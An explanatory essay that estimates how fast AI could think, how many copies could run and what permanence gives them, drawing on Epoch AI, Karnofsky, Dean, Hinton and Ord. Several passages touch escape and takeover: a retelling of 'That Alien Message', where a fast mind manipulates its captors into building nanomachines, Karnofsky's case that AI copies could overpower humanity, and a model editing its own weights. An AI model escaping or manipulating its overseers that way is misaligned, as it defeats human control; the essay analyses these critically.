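A model that wrote a million times faster than people speak would produce about 3 million tokens a second, or one every 300 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) or so. If it had 100 layers running in sequence, each layer would have about 3 nanoseconds, enough time for light to travel about 90 centimetres. Signals in wires are slower, so all the hardware that exchanges data within a layer would have to fit in a smaller space than that.

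Memory speed alone rules out today's approach. Reading 50 billion bytes of weights in 300 nanoseconds would take about 20,000 of the chips in the earlier example, and nobody could pack that many into so small a space. Keeping the weights on wafer-sized chips doesn't work either. Nakamura puts the delay between two wafers in the CS-4 at two microseconds, over six times the allowance for a whole token, and big models need many wafers. SnipVote's *Cerebras Deploys Trillion-Parameter AI Models* (2026), an AI-written digest of a Cerebras post, describes a model with three trillion weights spread over 59 wafers, with the same delay at each hop. The 58 hops would take 116 microseconds, which limits a model that writes one token at a time to about 8,600 tokens a second, or less than 3,000 times the speed of speech.

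Even with every weight built into the circuits, the arithmetic would take too long. The three nanoseconds available are about six cycles of a 2-gigahertz processor. A layer has to add up thousands of products, and the quickest simple way is to add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, until one total remains. Adding ten thousand numbers this way takes 14 rounds. At one round per cycle, a single sum would take more than twice the time available, and a layer needs several such sums one after another. The Taalas chip, which has no weights to fetch, is still almost 180 times too slow for the millionfold case, and its model is tiny by current standards.

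These limits apply to a particular design, which engineers could change. A model with ten layers would have ten times as long for each layer. Some systems already get around the one-token rule by having a small model predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. Others draft a whole passage and revise it in rounds. These methods usually make a model a few times faster, but the fastest large models would have to be thousands of times faster to reach 3 million tokens a second. Waiting for faster processors may not help much, since the clock speeds of ordinary processors have risen little since the mid-2000s.

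The example also equates writing a token with speaking one, but tokens are not thoughts. People do much of their thinking without words, and a strong chess player may see the right move sooner than she could name it. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning to reach a conclusion that an expert would see at once. In Artificial Analysis's test, GPT-5.6 Sol took about 92 seconds to begin its answer and about five seconds to write it. On other tasks, a model writes in one pass a program that would take a person all afternoon. So a model's speed advantage on real work may be much smaller or much larger than its advantage in producing tokens. A better model that needed a tenth as many tokens to solve a problem would solve it ten times faster on the same hardware.

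Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that trend continues, the cost will fall about a millionfold in ten years. The same budget would then run more instances, but each one wouldn't necessarily be faster. Thirty thousand instances writing 100 tokens a second each would together write 3 million tokens a second, but how useful that is depends on how well the work can be divided among them.

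### Emulated brains

The arithmetic of tokens and layers doesn't apply to Bostrom's own example of a speed superintelligence, the emulated human brain. If a brain performs about a hundred sequential steps per second, an emulation running a million times faster would have 10 nanoseconds for each step. The distances are also manageable, because light travels 2.5 million times as fast as the fastest nerve signals. The hardware could therefore be about two and a half times as wide as a brain without delaying those signals, and slower nerve fibres would leave more room.

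The speed-up is hard to estimate because it depends on how much computing each step takes. Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 10,000 allows a thousand sequential transistor operations per neural spike. To describe the kind of machine they mean, they start in If Anyone Builds It with a naive model in which each neuron is either firing or silent, and fixed circuits determine which neurons fire next. This machine would run at the speed of its transistors. But they think it probably wouldn't do the work of a brain, because real spikes vary in strength and timing, and it couldn't learn, because its rules are built in. They therefore suppose that it takes hundreds of transistors to represent each neuron's spikes.

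The thousand operations cover only the passing of a spike along a neuron. A machine would also have to compute whether the neuron fires, and Yudkowsky and Soares know of no consensus on how many transistors that would take. They would be surprised if it needed a sequence of well over a thousand. That guess is reasonable because biology tends to do things in parallel, but it shows what physics might allow, not how to build the machine. At hundreds of transistors for each of nearly 100 billion neurons, the machine would need tens of trillions of transistors, not counting those for the connections, which outnumber the neurons by thousands to one.

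Experts have disagreed widely about how much computing a brain does. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at the computer maker Thinking Machines where one minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people usually assume, so those computers might have been ten billion times too weak. The two estimates differ by a factor of ten million, as large as the ratio between the speeds of transistors and neurons. Vinge also mentions the far-fetched possibility of a human-equivalent mind built on weaker hardware, a mind that would be "literally slow". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain at any speed, and the first emulation could well think more slowly than the person it copied.

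### What a million times the speed would be worth

If someone overcame all these obstacles, a mind running a million times faster than a person would experience a million weeks in one week. That is about 20,000 years, roughly four times as long as people have kept written records. It would get through a 40-year career in about 20 minutes. This would be an overwhelming advantage on problems that require only thought, such as finding a proof that a good mathematician could find in a lifetime.

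The comparison with history is less sound. Humanity's progress over 20,000 years came from billions of people with different experiences, who tested ideas in the world and corrected one another. A single fast mind would have one person's habits and blind spots for all that time, and it would have to wait for any physical experiment. Vinge himself thought that such a mind would probably "burn out in a few weeks of outside time", though the mind would experience those weeks as tens of thousands of years.

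A fast language model would have a similar problem. GPT-5.6 Sol can take in about a million tokens at once. At 3 million tokens a second, it would fill that space in a third of a second, so it would have to condense or discard its earlier work about 1.8 million times in the week. Speed also doesn't extend a model's time horizon. A faster model could attempt more tasks in a week, but it might still be unable to carry a single project through 20,000 years of work.

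The most vivid case for speed is a short story, *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008). On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit a second. The bits form pictures of another universe, about one every ten years, and physicists work out much of that universe's physics from the first few. Humanity concludes that it lives in a computer simulation run by slow and rather dim aliens. People learn the aliens' psychology, persuade them to grant internet access and trick one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the people.

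Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that human scientists come nowhere near the limit of what can be learned from evidence, where each bit of data can be expected to rule out half of the remaining possibilities. A superintelligence with a webcam, he writes, would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. The story also shows why a slow data link might not contain a much faster mind. It extends Vinge's example of the prisoner in the locked house, whose captors would barely have time to notice a plan.

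The story is much weaker evidence for what a millionfold speed-up could do. Half a billion years in three days is a speed-up of about 60 billion times. At a million times the aliens' speed, the people would have had about 8,000 years, less time than they spend studying the pictures before they can reply. They are also a civilization, with a hundred million people born into the team that carries out the plan, whereas the scenario's speed claim concerns one mind. They read the results of the aliens' experiments and need an alien's hands for the final step. The author also makes the physics simple enough to guess from a few pictures and the aliens unsuspecting, the two points on which a real escape would be most likely to fail.

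Vinge's example of the sped-up dog, by contrast, suggests that speed can't make up for abilities that a mind lacks, though Vinge adds that a dog's mind might do better if someone first "cleverly rewired" it. Bostrom (1997), *Genius dogs*, a message to an internet mailing list, offers a playful way to do without the rewiring. A trainer teaches twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine, a simple device that mathematicians use to define what any computer can compute. The dogs respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw. The trainer then copies their brains into a computer and runs them very fast while they follow a program that simulates a human genius. When a bored dog makes a mistake, the majority outvotes it and it gets a mild virtual shock.

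In principle this works, so a fast enough dog can take part in any thought. But the intelligence is in the program, which someone else had to write, and the dog only does the job of a transistor. The dog would also have to be sped up far more than a million times. If one second of a genius's thought took a quadrillion basic operations and a normal dog managed one a second, a dog running a million times faster would need about 32 years to produce it.

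The dog example may also be misleading about people. Unlike a dog, a person can invent writing and keep notes, and might design a better mind given enough time. Bostrom points out that anyone with enough paper, time and patience could carry out any program by hand, including one for a superintelligence. He guessed in 1997 that such a program might be short enough to memorize. A human-level mind running a million times faster would have plenty of time to follow the program, but it would have to discover the program first.

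## How many copies could run at once

The number of copies that can run at once depends on how much computing power the operator has and how much of it each copy uses. Unlike the steps within one copy, separate copies don't have to wait for each other, so running twice as many takes only twice the hardware.

### Training compute and running cost

Researchers count computing work in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Training a leading model takes far more of them than running one instance, so the computers that trained it can afterwards run many copies:

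*copies = training compute ÷ (compute per copy per second × running time)*

The number of copies that could run at once depends on the running time. A cluster that finished its training run in three months could run four times as many as the formula gives for a full year.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of training data, while writing a token takes about two operations per weight. The size of the model cancels out, so the computation used to train a model is enough to write about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. For a model trained on 50 trillion tokens, that is 150 trillion tokens, enough for about 48,000 copies to each write 100 tokens a second for a year. Training on more data therefore allows more copies, but making the model larger without adding data does not.

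Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He used it to argue that AI could overpower humanity without being superintelligent. His inputs came from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power transformative AI would need. Karnofsky assumed that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036, take 10^30 operations to train and use 10^14 operations a second to run. Dividing the training operations by the operations per second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years, so the computing used for training could run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. He expected the copies to earn money and rent more hardware, which could quickly bring their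 number into the billions.

The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs favor a high count. Cotra's central estimate of the compute needed to run one copy is ten times Karnofsky's figure, and her central estimate of the training compute available in 2036 is a tenth of his. Those two estimates together would give 3 million copies instead of 300 million. Karnofsky notes that Cotra's central assumptions as a whole would give a larger number than his, but they also put human-level AI later and its training needs higher. Under this formula, the more compute human-level AI takes to train, the more copies its developer can run once it exists.

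### The calculation for a 2026 model

No company has published both inputs for a leading 2026 model, so the calculation uses estimates for slightly older ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At 100 tokens a second, about the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, each copy would need between 10^13 and 6×10^13 operations a second. The formula gives between 260,000 and 1.6 million copies running for a year.

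This is at least 200 times fewer copies than Karnofsky estimated, because Grok 4's training run was 2,000 times smaller than the one he imagined. The range may also be too high, because memory limits how much of a chip's arithmetic capacity an operator can use when running a model. Epoch AI assumes 5 to 30 percent, whereas a typical assumption for training is 40 percent. Correcting for the difference lowers the range to about 30,000 to 1.2 million copies.

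Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would grow from Grok 4's size to Karnofsky's 10^30 operations in just under five years. The number of copies would probably grow more slowly, because developers use some of the extra computing to train bigger models, which take more computing to run. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected training runs of about 2×10^28 operations by early 2027, 40 times as large as Grok 4's, for models with about ten trillion active weights. But each copy would need 2×10^15 operations a second to write 100 tokens a second, so the formula gives only about 317,000 copies running for a year, near the bottom of the range for current models.

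### Counting all the chips

The formula counts only the computing power used for one training run, and a large developer has more than that. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 handled about 19 trillion tokens a day, based on usage statistics and the computing power of all the chips OpenAI used to run its models.

Epoch AI estimates in two ways how many human workers these tokens equal. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a METR task that takes a skilled person an hour. By this measure, the output equals that of 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimates 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

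An older method divides the available computing power by the brain's, which many researchers put at around 10^15 operations a second. For OpenAI's chips, this gives only about 100,000 workers. The choice of method changes the answer about 70-fold, even for the same hardware. These workers can do only the tasks that GPT-5 can do, and Epoch AI does not suggest that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

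The METR figures also show how much work one copy can do. At 100 tokens a second, a copy writes 360,000 tokens an hour, so it would take between 17 minutes and nearly three hours to finish the one-hour task. Although it writes more than 30 times as fast as a person speaks, it does about as much work on such tasks as one person, or at best three or four.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips could write per second if they all ran Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40 percent of global AI computing power at the end of 2025. If each request had 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they could write 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could write only 500 million, because a chip has to keep a record of each instance's text in memory and read it again for every new token. Agents on long tasks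 are closer to the long-input case. At that rate, the chips could run about 14 million instances at 35 tokens a second each, the minimum speed Epoch AI considers acceptable.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a newer estimate by Jason Li. In October 2026, he calculated that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. "Millions of copies" is therefore a fair description of what the world's chips will soon be able to run. A single company could run fewer, since Dean expected the leading one to use 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing by the end of 2027, enough for 5 to 34 million of Li's agents. Amodei's "millions of instances" fits within this range, but his country of 50 million geniuses exceeds it.

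### More copies or faster ones

An operator can't maximize both the number of copies and their speed on the same hardware. Dean's example uses a thousand chips of a kind he expected in 2027, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with ten trillion weights takes up five terabytes in a compressed format. If the operator puts one model on each chip and fills most of the remaining memory with the records of running instances, the thousand chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second.

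The operator can make each copy faster by spreading each model over ten chips and running only ten copies on it. Each copy then writes 1,350 tokens a second, but only 1,000 copies can run at once. Making the copies 30 times faster reduces their number by a factor of 440, so total output falls by 93 percent. Multiplying the highest speed by the highest number of copies therefore counts the same chips twice.

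Dean's forecast is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over the research of a fictional leading company. He expected such a company to choose a point between these extremes. By the end of 2027, it would run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, which he put at ten words a second. His quarterly table gives somewhat lower figures, with 600,000 copies each writing 430 tokens a second in the last quarter. Either way, the copies use 6 percent of the company's computing power. Dean expected most of the rest to go to experiments, training and customers, because the company would have plenty of research labour but too little computing power for its experiments.

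### How the forecasts have held up

The hardware forecasts have done fairly well so far. Dean expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year, while Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts growth since 2022 at about 3.3-fold. His number of copies also looks reasonable. A company that had 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and used 6 percent of its share for AI researchers would be using about 1 percent of the world total. One percent of Li's range is 330,000 to 1.7 million agents, though they might not run at the speed Dean assumed.

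Training runs have probably grown more slowly than Dean expected. His fictional company completed a run of 10^27 operations by May 2025 and one of 4×10^27 by February 2026, which are two and eight times the size of the largest known real run. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review by the scenario's own publisher, AI Futures Project, estimates that no leading company had yet done a substantially larger run than OpenAI's for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The review calls this estimate very uncertain because companies keep such figures secret.

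The world's chips could already run millions of agents, but those agents could not yet replace skilled employees. The AI Futures Project found that progress on its measurable predictions had reached about 65 percent of the forecast pace. After also allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, it estimated that the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead of through 2027. In a November 2026 test summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Kelly Hong gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

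Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* on similar trends. He expected computing power and algorithmic efficiency each to grow about threefold a year, or tenfold together, and thought AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, judges the tenfold rate on track and says that investment has run ahead of his projections. Revenue is well behind the roughly $100 billion a year he sketched, at about $60 billion by the post's most generous estimate. Revenue affects how many copies can run because it eventually has to pay for the chips.

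### Ten billion times the effective compute

Genewein and colleagues also expect tenfold growth a year, a figure they get by multiplying three growth rates. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Over the past decade, spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten.

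Ten more years of this growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion. An operator could then run ten billion instances for every one that runs today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. Genewein and colleagues call the rate conservative and cite higher estimates, including those in MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

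Small errors in the yearly growth rate make a large difference over a decade. Growth of eightfold a year would give a factor of one billion rather than ten billion. The ten billion figure is also for copies of a model like today's. If developers use part of the growth to build larger models, as they have so far, they will have fewer but better copies.

The spending trend is the least likely to last. Growth of 2.5-fold a year for a decade would multiply spending by about 9,500. Dean forecasts that $600 billion will go to AI data centres in 2026. If that grew 2.5-fold a year, annual spending would exceed the output of the world economy within six years.

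Chips and electricity may slow the growth sooner. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's supply of two essential inputs in 2025, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory to processors. They can't get much more by outbidding other industries, so suppliers have to build new factories. Dean also expected growth in the number of chips to slow after 2027, from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year, because AI companies would by then be using a large share of the most advanced chip production.

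Epoch AI also found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. The largest AI data centres now draw about a gigawatt. Ten more doublings would bring a single site to about 1,000 gigawatts, roughly three quarters of the generating capacity that Dean projects for the United States in 2027. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip.

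Leading companies can also grow for a while by taking a larger share of existing chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing in 2025. Taking all of it would give them at most five times as much, and customers also want that computing. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a fixed model is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold.

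Genewein and colleagues also project that running costs will fall fourfold each year through better hardware and algorithms alone, without rising investment. Over ten years, that would cut costs by a factor of 4^10, or about a million. A workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The millionfold figure is much safer than the ten billion, though it still depends on ten more years of algorithmic progress at the recent rate.

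### The price of the best work

Copies are often expensive to run on the hardest tasks a model can do, although estimates of how many could run at once usually assume that each costs little. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated what AI agents cost for each hour of human work they replace. He used a METR chart showing how the length of task a model can complete rises with spending on tokens. The gains are fast at first and then level off, so each model has a task length at which it is cheapest per hour of human work.

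The models' lowest costs ranged from 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. Costs rose steeply near the limit of what the models could do. Grok 4's rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. On 90-minute tasks, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as the engineer, and failed half the time.

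The number of copies that could run depends heavily on the hourly cost. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. That would buy 50 million work-years of 2,000 hours each at 40 cents an hour, but only about 57,000 at $350 an hour.

Ord also found that models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He concludes that part of METR's trend comes from rising spending, and that the best performance may be too expensive for ordinary use when it first appears. He calls the evidence moderate. The chart covered only a few models, and METR's prices for the OpenAI models were partly guesses, which may have made those models look several times more expensive than they were.

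Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a related essay by Ord, accepts that new abilities can be costly at first but argues that the cost then falls. Ord compared only models that were among the best available when they came out, so his comparison didn't show how much cheaper the same abilities later became. Developers can train smaller models to imitate larger ones, and newer models often need fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 could match that score with 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given ability generally falls five- to tenfold a year, so a task that cost $50,000 at first might cost $500 two years later.

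In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI raised the estimate. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, they found that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The rate varies a lot between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on a harder one. Benchmarks may also exaggerate the trend, because small models that imitate large ones tend to do better on tests than in other work. Epoch AI's reply to Ord adds that models below a certain size probably can't be capable general agents, so the fall may slow.

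If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, the limit implied by Ord's figures is temporary. Work that cost $350 an hour would cost about $27 after one year and $2 after two. The $40 billion that bought 57,000 work-years would buy about 740,000 a year later and nearly 10 million a year after that. By then, the developer would also have better, more expensive models competing for the same chips. Genewein and colleagues expect this competition to be strongest where people use AI against each other, as in cybersecurity, because a defender with a million cheap copies of an old model may still lose to an attacker with the newest one.

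## What copies gain from not dying

The fourth premise is that copies persist indefinitely and share what they learn. The usual shorthand for this, "without mortality", covers four separate advantages of very different value.

### Four kinds of permanence

A model's weights can outlast any machine that runs them. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, explained this on the programme StarTalk in February 2026. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, he said people could save the weights, destroy all the hardware and later build new machines that follow the same instructions, and the model would come back to life. Storing the weights costs little, since a trillion of them, at one byte each, fit on an ordinary one-terabyte disk.

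An operator can also save and restore a running instance. This is fairly easy with a language model, because anyone who keeps the instance's text can continue from any earlier point in it. Restoring an agent is harder if it has already sent emails or spent money, since going back to an earlier point doesn't undo those actions.

A third advantage is that skills don't disappear through ageing or death. When a surgeon retires, her successor needs a decade or more of training, whereas a model will still have the skills it has today in ten years. But its knowledge goes out of date, because its weights reflect the world as it was when training ended.

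Finally, an agent can work without stopping. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them, so an agent that never rests works about 4.4 times as many hours. This gain is useful but small compared with the scenario's other numbers.

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow with more computing power. Three are faster input and output, faster internal processing and a larger working memory. The other three, which concern permanence, are lossless copying, high-bandwidth sharing of experience and the ability to move to different hardware, perhaps while running. They suggest that a digital mind might lose almost nothing by dying, because someone could restore a perfect backup. They present these advantages as possible in principle.

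### Mortal and immortal computation

Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls digital models immortal because the same model can run on physically different machines. This requires two digital chips of the same type to do exactly the same thing when given the same instructions, which takes precise manufacturing and a lot of energy.

Hinton calls the alternative mortal computation, and brains are an example of it. A low-power analog machine could learn to exploit the electrical quirks of its own circuits, but what it learned would be useless on any other machine and would be lost when the hardware failed. Another machine could acquire the knowledge only by imitating the first machine's outputs. Hinton compares this to education, which he calls "a slow and painful process".

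Digital hardware uses more energy than analog hardware partly because of how it multiplies. In an analog circuit, a voltage across a conductor produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, so the circuit multiplies in one step. A digital chip multiplying two 16-bit numbers has to combine 256 pairs of bits and add up the results. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a leading AI chip on about 1,000. The gap per copy can be much smaller, because one chip can run dozens of copies at once.

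At a 2023 panel, transcribed in MIT CBMM's *CBMM10 Panel*, Hinton said that digital intelligence was probably a better form of intelligence, but that it needed too much energy to evolve, so people had to create it. He had changed his mind after believing for 50 years that making AI more like the brain would make it work better.

*Mortal Computation* (2023), by Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston, takes the opposite view, that AGI may require mortal computation. The progress of digital models since then makes this harder to believe but doesn't weaken the argument about energy.

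### Three ways to share learning

Hinton thinks digital intelligence is better mainly because copies can pool what they learn. Each copy studies different data and works out how it would change its weights. The copies then average these changes, and all of them apply the result. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he estimates that copies with a trillion weights exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they do this.

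A person passes on far less by speaking. *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*, a set of notes on one of his lectures, gives his figure of about 100 bits per sentence. At that rate, a trillion bits would take ten billion sentences. Saying them at six seconds each would take about 1,900 years. A fast data-centre link of 400 gigabits a second could carry the same number of bits in 2.5 seconds.

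The comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage, because most of the trillion bits describe tiny adjustments, many of them redundant, while a sentence such as "the bridge is closed" may tell a driver everything she needs to know.

Averaging works only if the copies have the same design and start from the same weights. The millionth weight could serve unrelated functions in two models trained separately, so averaging the models would produce nonsense. Copies whose weights have diverged a little can still be combined. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes model merging, in which engineers train versions of one base model on different tasks, subtract the base weights from each and add the differences together. The changes can conflict, so some methods drop the smallest and reconcile those that would move a weight in opposite directions.

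Copies can also pool recorded experience. One copy's inputs, actions and results can become training data for any other model, even one with different weights. Genewein and colleagues caution that watching someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. A log might record that a doctor prescribed a drug and the patient recovered, but not the symptom that led the doctor to choose it.

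Copies can also write to each other, which doesn't require shared weights and lets people read the messages. Ordinary models write only about 30 times as fast as people speak, which is far slower than exchanging weight changes, but millions of copies can read the same note at once. A weakness of text, for machines as for people, is that the writer has to know what is worth writing down.

### What a copy keeps today

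The averaging that Hinton describes is already routine during training, when thousands of chips process different data and combine their weight changes. He says this lets chatbots learn thousands of times more than any one person. After release, the weights are fixed, so the instances that serve customers do no averaging.

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three ways a system can keep learning after release. It can use its context, the text it can take in at once, which is lost when the session ends. It can save information in an outside store, such as a memory file, and look it up in later sessions. Or it can change its weights. The first two are widely used, and the third is still a research topic.

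Most of what an instance learns on a job is lost unless the instance writes it down or its developer uses the record for training. *When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that memory files work like the summaries agents write when their context fills up. In both cases, one instance leaves compressed notes for another. The post predicts that such notes will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models get better at writing and using them.

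An agent's notes can leave out important information. Hou and colleagues cite a case in which an agent's summary omitted the reason for a hard-won improvement, so later work could undo it without anyone noticing. Longer contexts help only up to a point, because even a million tokens run out and models use information unevenly depending on where it appears in the text. Skills saved as code can last better. The agent Voyager stores each new skill as a program in a library, where learning another skill can't damage it.

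### Continual learning in 2026

Changing a model's weights would let it absorb experience more fully, but new training can damage what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Hou and colleagues describe experiments on models with one to seven billion weights, in which successive rounds of training eroded reasoning, reading comprehension and specialist knowledge. The larger models in that range lost more. An operator can always go back to the old file, but the old and new skills are then in separate models.

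The problem looks less severe than it once did. Some of the apparent loss is recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it properly. Mixing a small amount of old data into the new kept the damage close to negligible in models of up to 10 billion weights. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives rewards, causes less forgetting than training on examples from other sources, because it tends to find solutions that change the model's behaviour little.

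Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a limited number of test runs. They blocked the usual training methods. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. The model withdrew its edit at the end of five of the first eight sessions that included a final check. Smaller models from the same family either made no edit or made one that broke them.

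This result is striking, but it doesn't yet show a model accumulating experience, because each session started again from the original weights. The task was to repair a known failure in which answers ran out of tokens or got stuck in repetition. In one case the unedited model had repeated the same sentence 549 times. The 27-billion-weight model also repaired a copy of itself that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, raising the copy's score on maths problems from zero to 33 percent, though an operator with a backup would reload that instead.

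Some people at Anthropic expected faster progress. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei saw evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed, and that Sholto Douglas predicted it would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. The published research doesn't support this so far. Hou and colleagues' August survey treats continual learning as an open problem, and in November Fan and colleagues still described the normal language model as trained once and then frozen.

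Pacchiardi and colleagues note that copies with different users would develop differently, and some might lose their safety training. The more the copies learned separately, the more they would differ and the harder it would be to average their weights. Developers could limit this drift by merging the copies often, but that would keep them alike, which has drawbacks when they work as a team.

### Long tasks and accumulated mistakes

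A long working life is valuable only if the work stays on track. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how AI agents fail. He assumed a constant chance of failure for each minute that a person would need for the task, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Each agent then has a half-life, which is the same as its 50 percent time horizon:

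*chance of success = (1/2)^(task length ÷ half-life)*

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time at one-hour tasks would succeed 25 percent of the time at two hours and about 6 percent at four. One would expect this if a task consisted of many steps that all had to go right and the agent rarely recovered from a mistake.

The model fitted METR's data reasonably well. It implies that an agent's 80 percent horizon is about a third of its 50 percent horizon, whereas METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the ratio at only a quarter to a sixth. People also did much better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20 percent of the time on 12-hour tasks, for which the model predicts less than 1 percent.

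In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his hypothesis in response to an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had added an exponent, *k*, to the curve, so that the chance of success is (1/2)^((task length ÷ half-life)^*k*). With *k* equal to 1, this is Ord's original model, and with a lower *k* the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For a worker who succeeds half the time at one hour, the three values of *k* give these chances:

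| Task length | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The correction raises the predicted chance of success on long tasks but lowers it on short ones that must go right. With a 27-hour horizon, the original model gives a 99 percent chance of success on tasks of about 23 minutes. The corrected model, with *k* at 0.6, gives that chance only on tasks of about a minute and a half. Ord calls such figures deeply uncertain, because another curve that fits the data about equally well gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long.

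In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) shows that the failure rate may only appear to fall. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, low for some tasks and high for others. Successes on long tasks will come mostly from the easy kind, so the combined curve will flatten even though no agent becomes more reliable as it works. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

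Repeated runs of the same task can help to separate the two explanations. If the failure rate stays constant during a task, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single attempt at a two-hour task. If the rate falls, both should succeed no more often than that. In one release of METR's data, Zhao found that for five leading models, both attempts succeeded more often than a single attempt at a task twice as long, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. It could also mean that human completion time is a poor guide to difficulty. In a newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times, so nobody yet knows whether agents become more or less reliable as a task goes on.

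Saved states could let an unreliable agent finish a long project. A project of 8,100 hours, about four years of one person's work, might be divided into 300 stages of 27 hours. An agent that succeeds at each stage half the time has practically no chance of completing all 300 without a failure. But if a reliable test follows each stage, and the operator restores the last good state after every failure, the agent needs an average of two attempts per stage, or 600 in all, twice as many as if it never failed.

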